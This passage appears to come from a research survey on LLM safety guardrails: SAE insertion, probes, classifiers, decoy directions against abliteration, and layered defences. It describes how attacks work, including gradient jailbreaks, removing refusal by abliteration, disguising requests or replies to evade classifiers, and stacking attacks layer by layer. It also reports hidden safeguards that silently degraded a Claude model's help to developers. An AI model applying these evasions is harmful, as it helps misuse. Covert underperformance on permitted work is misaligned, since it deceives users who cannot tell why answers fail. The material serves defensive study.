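### The SAE-insertion study

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested attacks that search through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They inserted a public SAE at one intermediate layer in each of six models, ranging from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.3 70B, and passed only its reconstruction to the later layers.

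This bottleneck discards the reconstruction error but doesn't suppress any chosen features. The study therefore provides evidence about discarding the error, which most guardrails keep, but no direct evidence about suppressing features for weapons or fraud.

The researchers used two white-box attacks that add a string of text to a harmful request. GCG uses gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. BEAST works without gradients and builds its string by comparing many candidate continuations. When the target model had an SAE, both attacks searched with the SAE in place, and GCG's gradients passed through it. GCG was limited to 500 steps per request.

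With the SAE, GCG's median success rate across the six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, and BEAST's fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer with no attack and with GCG, out of about 218 requests per model and condition.

| Model | Plain request, no SAE | Plain request, with SAE | GCG against the ordinary model | Same GCG text, with SAE | GCG optimised through the SAE |
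|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

Testing a guardrail only with attacks made for the unprotected model can overstate its protection. On Gemma 2 9B, text optimised against the ordinary model succeeded 77.3% of the time on that model but only 9.2% of the time after the researchers inserted the SAE, roughly an eightfold reduction. When GCG optimised the text with the SAE in place, it succeeded 38.1% of the time, about half the original rate. Adapting the attack also raised its success rate on the other two Gemma models and on Mistral.

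Adapting the attack made it less effective on the two Llama models. The adapted attack succeeded less often than the plain request with no added text, which suggests that the search was failing, not that the models had become hard to attack. Llama 3.1 8B also answered more plain harmful requests with the SAE in place than without it, so the SAE bottleneck seems to have weakened some of its refusals.

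A determined user would choose whichever attack works best. If we count only the most successful of the plain request and the two kinds of GCG text for each model, the median success rate is about 53% without the SAE and 25% with it. The SAE still roughly halves the attacker's success, but this is a smaller reduction than the fall from 55.0% to 19.05%.

The defence also lowers BEAST's success, but this is weaker evidence because the attack was already weak. On four of the six ordinary models, BEAST's text did worse than the plain request.

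### What made the SAE effective

Saiyed and colleagues varied the SAE's sparsity and position. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE that had about 11 active features per token, and 21.2% with one that had about 310. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256. A sparser SAE usually discards more of the activation, so some of this protection may come from the model becoming less able to follow any request.

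The SAE also worked better in earlier layers. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% at layer 35. On Qwen 2.5 7B, none succeeded with it at layer 7, while 59.6% did at layer 23, about the same as the 58.8% without an SAE. Saiyed and colleagues favour intermediate layers because very early SAEs changed the models' behaviour in other ways. For example, Gemma answered more plain harmful requests.

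These comparisons used text optimised against the ordinary models, so they don't show which sparsity or layer would work best against an adaptive attacker. For Qwen with an SAE at layer 19, the team reported 32.4% for this reused text and 38.2% for text optimised through the SAE.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity between GCG's gradients at successive steps rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the search ended further from its goal. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the bottleneck leaves the attack fewer useful directions to explore. They argue that the protection does not come from hiding the gradients, since these pass through the SAE.

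That argument isn't conclusive. An SAE sets most features to zero, and a feature at zero passes on no gradient, so the gradients GCG uses don't show when switching that feature on would help the attack. A different search method might find attacks that GCG missed. BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, also did worse against the SAE. This supports the researchers' view, but BEAST was already a weak attack.

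Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks share a set of features, which a builder might then try to suppress, but much of the overlap between attacks may arise because strings of the same type resemble each other. Attack strings made for different models activated overlapping sets of features, with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their overlap with random text was only 0.09, but pieces of random text overlapped with one another by 0.33, almost as much as the attack strings did.

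### How the budget and the judge affected the results

The main results cover only attacks limited to 500 steps of GCG, so the team also tested 1,500 steps on 50 requests and two models. The extra steps didn't help text optimised against the ordinary model get past the SAE. Its success rate fell from 10% to 4% on Gemma 2 9B and stayed at 34% on Llama 3.1 8B. The team concludes that longer optimisation alone doesn't easily overcome the SAE.

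But that text had not been optimised through the SAE. Text that had been did improve with more steps, at least against the ordinary models, where its success rate rose from 32% to 38% on Gemma and from 24% to 64% on Llama. The researchers don't report how often the longer search succeeded against the model with the SAE still in place, which is the figure that matters most.

The team also tried 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts that needed no access to the model's internals. According to one automated judge, the SAE lowered the average success rate from 23.2% to 16.0%. According to another, the rate fell from 44.8% to 41.4%, which is within the margin of error. A simple check for refusal phrases classed 96.0% of the replies as successful attacks without the SAE and 96.9% with it. A researcher could therefore report a useful defence or no effect, depending on the judge.

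### Which attackers the published guardrails have faced

The table lists the attacks used in the main results for ten defences. An automated attacker counts as reacting if it uses the model's replies to write its next attempt. A dash means the main results include no such test.

| Defence | Existing jailbreaks | Automated attacker that reacts | People over several turns | Search through the defence |
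|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues: static clamping | – | – | – | – |
| O'Brien and colleagues: refusal clamp | Single prompts, and GCG text made for the unclamped model | PAIR, and Crescendo with up to 10 turns | – | – |
| Muhamed and colleagues: DSG | – | – | – | – |
| Khoriaty and colleagues: Refusal Clamp | – | – | – | One question, 200 rounds |
| Assogba and colleagues: CC-Delta | Twelve attacks | PAIR with up to 20 turns | – | – |
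| Lu and colleagues: capping | 1,100 persona-based prompts | – | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues: AdaSteer | Seven methods | – | – | – |
| Luo and colleagues: DACO | JailBreakV-28K | – | – | – |
| *CounterSteer* | Replayed attacks | Up to 48 tries per case | – | – |
| Saiyed and colleagues: SAE insertion | 1,500 prompts | – | – | GCG and BEAST, with a fixed budget |

DSG was tested against an attacker who retrains the model through the provider's interface, which is a different threat from jailbreaking. None of the ten defences was tested against people who kept up an attack over several turns. Only two, SAE insertion and the Refusal Clamp, were tested against attacks found by searching through the defence itself. SAE insertion doesn't suppress chosen features, and the Refusal Clamp test covered a single question. The published attack success rates against feature-suppression guardrails are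 therefore mostly lower bounds on what a skilled and patient attacker could achieve.

### When the weights are public

A guardrail in the serving software is code that runs alongside the model and isn't part of the weights. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can load them into software that lacks this code, without having to find a jailbreak or evade a gate. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own clamp.

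Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a hosted model can also change it, limit access to it, take it offline and monitor how people use it. The developer has none of these controls over a copy on somebody else's computer.

Refusal training stays in a model's weights when they are shared, but users can remove it. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) recounts earlier research which found that refusal in thirteen chat models depended on a single direction in the residual stream, and that removing it left several general abilities largely intact. This removal is usually called abliteration, and free tools automate it. By one count, more than 8,600 public models have altered safety behaviour, with tens of millions of downloads.

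Protecting released weights is therefore harder than resisting jailbreaks. A fair test assumes that attackers have white-box access and, as *INSEP* (2026) puts it, effectively unbounded computing time. It lets them edit the weights, retrain the model and repeat an attack on a model they have already altered. Researchers should also check that the altered model still writes sensible answers, because a model that complies but writes gibberish is of little use to an attacker. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* proposes removing refusal repeatedly and reporting the attack's success after every round to show how quickly a defence fails.

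*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that no change to the weights can make it impossible to recover a removed ability, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The realistic aim is to make recovery take more resources. The study tested methods for removing a dangerous ability after an evaluation has found it. The removal had to resist retraining, resist abliteration and leave other skills intact, and none of the methods met all three requirements. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simple attacks also defeat defences meant to stop harmful retraining.

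### Decoy Direction Optimization

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) presents a method, DDO, that is meant to protect refusals inside the released weights. Abliteration depends on finding the refusal direction, which attackers estimate from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. DDO adds a second, much larger difference between these activations, so the attacker finds and removes this decoy and leaves the refusal mechanism in place.

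DDO works in four steps:

1. Estimate the refusal direction r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.
2. Choose neurons that contribute little to the model's output.
3. Rewire each chosen neuron so that it measures the activation's component along r and pushes the activation along a decoy direction u, at right angles to r.
4. Train the decoy directions so that the model still refuses harmful prompts, behaves normally on harmless ones and keeps refusing under a simulated attack.

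If a is the component along r, the neuron adds

s · βa² / (1 + e^(−βa)) · u

where s and β are constants that set the strength. With β = 1, the middle factor is 15.7 when a = 4, but only 0.73 when a = 1 and 0.29 when a = −4. A harmful prompt that strongly activates the refusal direction therefore produces a far larger decoy than a harmless one.

For example, suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3 along the refusal direction and by 30 along the decoy. The attacker's estimate then points almost entirely along the decoy, and its overlap with the refusal direction is 3/√(3² + 30²), or about 0.1. Removing the estimated direction leaves about 99% of the refusal component.

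An attacker who removes several directions could get past one decoy, so the defender may need more. All the decoys must share the available strength, B. If the defender spreads it evenly over k decoys, each has strength B/√k, so four decoys are each half as strong as a single one. The defender must therefore choose between strong protection against a simple attack and weaker protection against a broader one.

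The table shows results on Llama 3 8B. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last gives the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered before any attack. RepBend and ReFAT retrain the model, as circuit breakers do.

| Defence | Standard abliteration | Automated weight editing, 200 trials | Repeated abliteration, worst of eight rounds | Harmless questions answered |
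|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |

DDO protected refusals against standard abliteration about as well as the best retraining methods, keeping the attack's success rate below 10% in six model families. One optimisation run took about two minutes on a single GPU. But an attacker who re-estimated the refusal direction after each removal eventually succeeded more than half the time against each of the four defences. The repeated removals also made the model somewhat worse. After eight rounds, the model protected by DDO scored 5.82 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.89 for the original model.

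The 1.8% comes from a version of DDO with one decoy neuron per layer, and the 65% from a version with eight groups of decoys, meant to withstand repeated attacks. In a separate experiment, an attack that removes a single direction succeeded 10% of the time against one group of decoys and 27% of the time against four. The version built for repeated attacks may therefore do worse against standard abliteration than the table suggests.

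DDO protected against some jailbreaks better than others. With an additional step to reduce needless refusals, it lowered GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 0.4%, but PAIR's only from 55.1% to 36.3%. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that GCG suppresses the refusal direction, while PAIR changes the meaning of the request.

The tests also leave out two obvious attacks, retraining the model and using its original weights from before DDO. All the models in the main comparison already have public, unprotected versions, so a real attacker could download one. DDO could protect a new model only if its developer applied it before the first release, and even then a short retraining run might remove the refusals.

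## Combining feature suppression with other defences

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can run several defences at once. Besides suppressing features, it can have a second model read each conversation, train a small detector on the model's activations, or retrain the model to respond differently to harmful requests. Any of these could replace feature suppression or back it up.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

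A classifier here is a language model that judges whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on machine-written conversations that illustrate rules about what to allow and forbid. The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic reports that this version increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. When the company offered rewards for breaking it, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

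*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes more weaknesses found in further testing. Some attackers scattered a request through a longer harmless text. Others had the model reply in disguised language that looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't read the question. Such disguises also make the model less capable, and two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Because the loss varied so much, the team expected attackers to find disguises that reduced the model's capability less.

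The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more. To reduce the cost, they screened all traffic with a cheaper check and sent only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

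| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious breaks found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the system that used the least compute had been as easy to break as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed over the course of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original classifiers, but the version of those classifiers in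 their table refused only 0.073%, so the new design can't account for most of that fall.

Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the reward programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Probes that read activations

Probes are far smaller than these classifiers because they reuse activations the model has already computed. A linear probe takes the activation h and computes

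p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w and b are learned numbers and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Like capping, it measures how far h extends along a direction. The system then acts on the measurement and leaves h unchanged.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must produce a score at every token. If the same innocent opening leads to a harmful ending in one example and a harmless one in another, ordinary training pushes p towards 50% on the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens and weight each position's error by e to the power of its averaged score. If two positions have averaged scores of −3 and 3, the second gets 99.8% of their combined weight. The probe can then rate the opening harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm is penalised heavily.

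A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, about 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed by a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On a fixed set of human-written attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 held the attack success rate to about 1.4%, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

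Probes can fail when real inputs differ from the training examples, especially in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

This can happen when an alarm depends on the average score across tokens. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 4, each harmless token scores −1, and a positive average raises the alarm. A 50-token harmful prompt averages 4 and raises it. If the same passage is part of a 10,000-token document that is otherwise harmless, the average falls to about −0.98 and the alarm stays off. DSG's gate has the same weakness.

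Kramár and colleagues' remedy, MultiMax, scores every token along several learned directions and adds up the highest score from each direction, so surrounding text can't dilute a high score. The new designs helped with long inputs, but the team says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The study covered only prompts, so it doesn't show how well the probes would detect harm that first appears in a reply.

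### Retraining the model

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both change the model's weights, so they add essentially no computation to each reply. They differ in what they train the model to do with a harmful request.

Circuit breakers aim to make harmful content unusable inside the model. Let r be the original model's activation for a text and r′ the retrained model's activation for the same text. Training minimises two penalties:

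on harmful texts: max(0, cos(r, r′))

on harmless texts: ‖r − r′‖

At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the first penalty is highest. The penalty reaches 0 when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The later layers then no longer receive the harmful content in the form they learned to use. The second penalty keeps harmless activations where they were. Developers usually apply the change through low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them.

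Latent adversarial training prepares the model for interference with its activations. It solves a problem with two opposing parts:

minimise over the weights: the largest loss(h + δ) for any push δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss is high when the model gives a harmful answer. At each step, the training program searches for the small change δ to the activations that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely despite it. Researchers hope that a jailbreak, whatever its wording, affects the activations in a similar way to one of these changes.

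These methods can damage the model, and Assogba and colleagues found a loss of fluency in their tests. They also point out that latent adversarial training leaves the developer with one fixed balance between safety and usefulness, whereas the strength of CC-Delta remains adjustable. A retrained model also gives reviewers no signal of which responses to check, because it produces an ordinary refusal when the training works and an ordinary-looking answer when it doesn't.

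Retraining could also interfere with a feature guardrail. Circuit-breaker training is designed to change the model's activations on harmful text, so features that used to fire on that text may no longer do so. A builder who wants to use both defences should retrain the model first and then choose which features to suppress.

### Changing the answer or flagging the request

When a detector flags a request, the developer can have the service refuse openly, pass the request to a weaker model, save the conversation for a reviewer or suspend the account. Reviewers can also catch mistaken flags and use them to improve the detector. But when a clamp garbles an honest user's answer, the error looks like any other mistake by the model, and the user and the company may never learn the cause.

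Records can also reveal patterns that no single request shows. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Claude now assesses its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June, Anthropic has used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

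On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the stronger classifier is always right, false alarms would outnumber correct flags by about 13 to one. That is acceptable for ranking conversations for reviewers, but not for refusing requests automatically. The assessment also comes after the reply, so it can't stop the first harmful answer.

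If the detector uses SAE features, the record can include reasons for each classification. Bricken and colleagues built small decision trees that classified a prompt by checking whether a few features had fired, such as one for contagious or dangerous pathogens. The trees were less accurate than their main classifiers but far easier to read.

Suppression still has some advantages over other defences. A detector that triggers a refusal needs a threshold, and requests that score just below it go through unchanged. A guardrail such as AdaSteer can instead steer the model more strongly the more suspicious a request looks. Suppression can also preserve the harmless part of an interaction, as when the capped Qwen model kept playing an information broker but declined the illegal requests. It doesn't require anyone to store or read conversations, which matters to customers with confidential data.

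Feature suppression may also give an attacker less information than a refusal would. A refusal makes it obvious that the last wording failed, while an attacker might mistake a vague or subtly wrong answer for success. But such an answer would also mislead an honest researcher whose request triggers the guardrail by mistake, and a wrong answer about handling a toxin could hurt somebody. A developer who hides the guardrail to mislead attackers has to be confident that it rarely acts on harmless requests.

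If a guardrail has a gate, the service can log each time the gate opens, notify the user, or both. An always-on clamp has no comparable event to log because it applies to every user.

### What developers run in late 2026

Large developers' published accounts mostly describe detection. Anthropic built the probe-and-classifier system in the last row of the table to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without affecting what users received. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

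DSG's gate is set to flag harmless text about as often as Anthropic's probe passes traffic to a second stage. It could therefore also serve as a first stage, with a slower classifier confirming each flag before the clamp is applied.

The 0.05% figure doesn't apply to every model, because it depends on how cautious the developer chooses to be. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's hacking ability, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and vetted organisations can use the more permissive Mythos version. This is easy to arrange with external classifiers and would be harder if the restrictions were in the weights.

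This caution measurably lowers performance. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that safeguards against cyberattacks caused Fable 5.1 to score 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in Anthropic's own comparison. According to paddo, the tasks had nothing to do with attacks. The post also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations ran on the fallback model that takes over after a flag. A service that hands flagged requests to a weaker model therefore has to defend that model too.

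Developers can adjust a classifier after release without changing the model. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well it would block techniques nobody had yet found. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The size of that cut suggests that the old settings had been blocking many harmless biology questions.

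Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in the public version of Gemini. In their tests, a probe that passed only the prompts it could not classify confidently to Gemini 2.5 Flash, fewer than one in ten, missed fewer attacks than Flash alone. One such combination also made fewer errors overall at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, though the margins of error were wide.

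According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and only content that does goes to a second classifier, which uses more compute. Because the first stage screens for topic rather than for signs of an attack, as Anthropic's does, it presumably sends more ordinary biology questions to the second stage than Anthropic's would.

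Interpretability research is also used in production, again mainly for detection. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The interpretability team's main concern is misbehaviour by the model itself. Newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Stopping a user who wants help with a weapon is a different task, and monitors that succeed at one may fail at the other.

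None of the three companies appears to have said publicly that it suppresses harmful features in a deployed model. The closest statement is a passage from the model card for Claude Fable 5, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026). It describes safeguards that make Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors" or a light form of retraining. In the passage, Anthropic doesn't specify which of these methods it used or mention SAE features. The safeguards also had a different purpose from blocking weapons knowledge.

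The reaction bears on the choice between suppressing and detecting, because the safeguards were invisible to users by design. Ready, a software developer who trains small models for a travel service, objected that he could no longer tell whether a bad answer meant that Claude was confused, that the problem had no solution or that a hidden rule had taken effect. Anthropic said the safeguards would affect 0.03% of developers, but that can't reassure a developer who doesn't know whether he is among them. Critics called the practice "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the release, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

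### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a feature guardrail lets through 20% of harmful requests and a filter on the replies lets through 10%. The share that gets past both is

20% × (the share of the guardrail's misses that the filter also misses)

Suppose a guardrail misses 20% of harmful requests, and a filter applied after it would miss 10% on its own. If the two fail independently, the filter misses 10% of the requests that reach it, so 2% of all harmful requests get past both. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the guardrail, the filter misses half of the requests that reach it, and 10% get past both. The guardrail then adds nothing, because the filter would have stopped everything the guardrail stops.

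Real pairs of defences probably fall somewhere between, since some requests are difficult for both. Suppose a tenth of the harmful requests are in an unusual language, and that the guardrail misses 65% of these and the filter 55%. On the rest, the guardrail misses 15% and the filter 5%. The overall rates are still 20% and 10%. Even if the failures are independent within each group, the share that gets past both is

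0.1 × 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 4.25%

which is more than twice the 2% that the simple multiplication gives.

Defences that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, even though all three learned from similar data. A weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than either did alone. The reported improvement may be slightly too large, because the team chose the weights using the same attacks it tested on.

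Bricken and colleagues had hoped that classifiers using a model's internals would fail on different inputs from other safeguards, so that developers could combine them. But their feature-based classifiers and the ones using ordinary activations failed on the same formatting requests, because both were trained on the same flawed examples. This is a reason to pair a feature guardrail with a text classifier trained on separate data. A probe on the same features as the guardrail's gate would probably miss many of the same requests.

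The defences can also interfere with each other. A probe placed after a clamp reads activations that the clamp has already changed, so strongly suppressing a "weapons" feature could cause the probe to classify a dangerous request as harmless. Placing the probe at a layer before the clamp avoids this. Partial suppression might make a harmful reply vaguer but still useful, and a filter trained on explicit replies could then miss it.

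An attacker who can test prompts and tell which layer stopped each one can get past both in fewer attempts by working on one layer at a time. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, someone trying unrelated wordings at random would need 50 attempts on average. An attacker who starts with the filter needs 10 attempts on average to find a wording that gets past it. If they keep that wording and vary the rest of the prompt, getting past the guardrail takes another 5, for a total of 15. This assumes that the second set of changes doesn't undo the first, which won't always hold.

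The attacker also discards prompts that beat only one layer and builds on those that beat both, so the prompts that finally reach the service tend to beat both defences. The attacker's success rate could even exceed 10%, because both original rates were measured on prompts that nobody had tuned to these defences.

Flagging prompts and taking action against accounts can restore some of the advantage. In the 15-attempt search, the filter would catch about nine prompts before the attacker found a wording that worked. A provider that suspended accounts after five flags would usually end the search early, unless the attacker opened more accounts or practised on a copy of the system. If a guardrail suppressed features silently and kept no log, the provider would have no such warning.

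A developer has to attack two layers together to find out how much their failures overlap, and automation makes such tests practical on a large scale. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of bug-bounty participants combined. It compared them on its biological-weapons classifiers. Running the same kind of search against a feature guardrail and a filter at once would measure their combined failure rate directly. A well-funded attacker could presumably build a similar tool.
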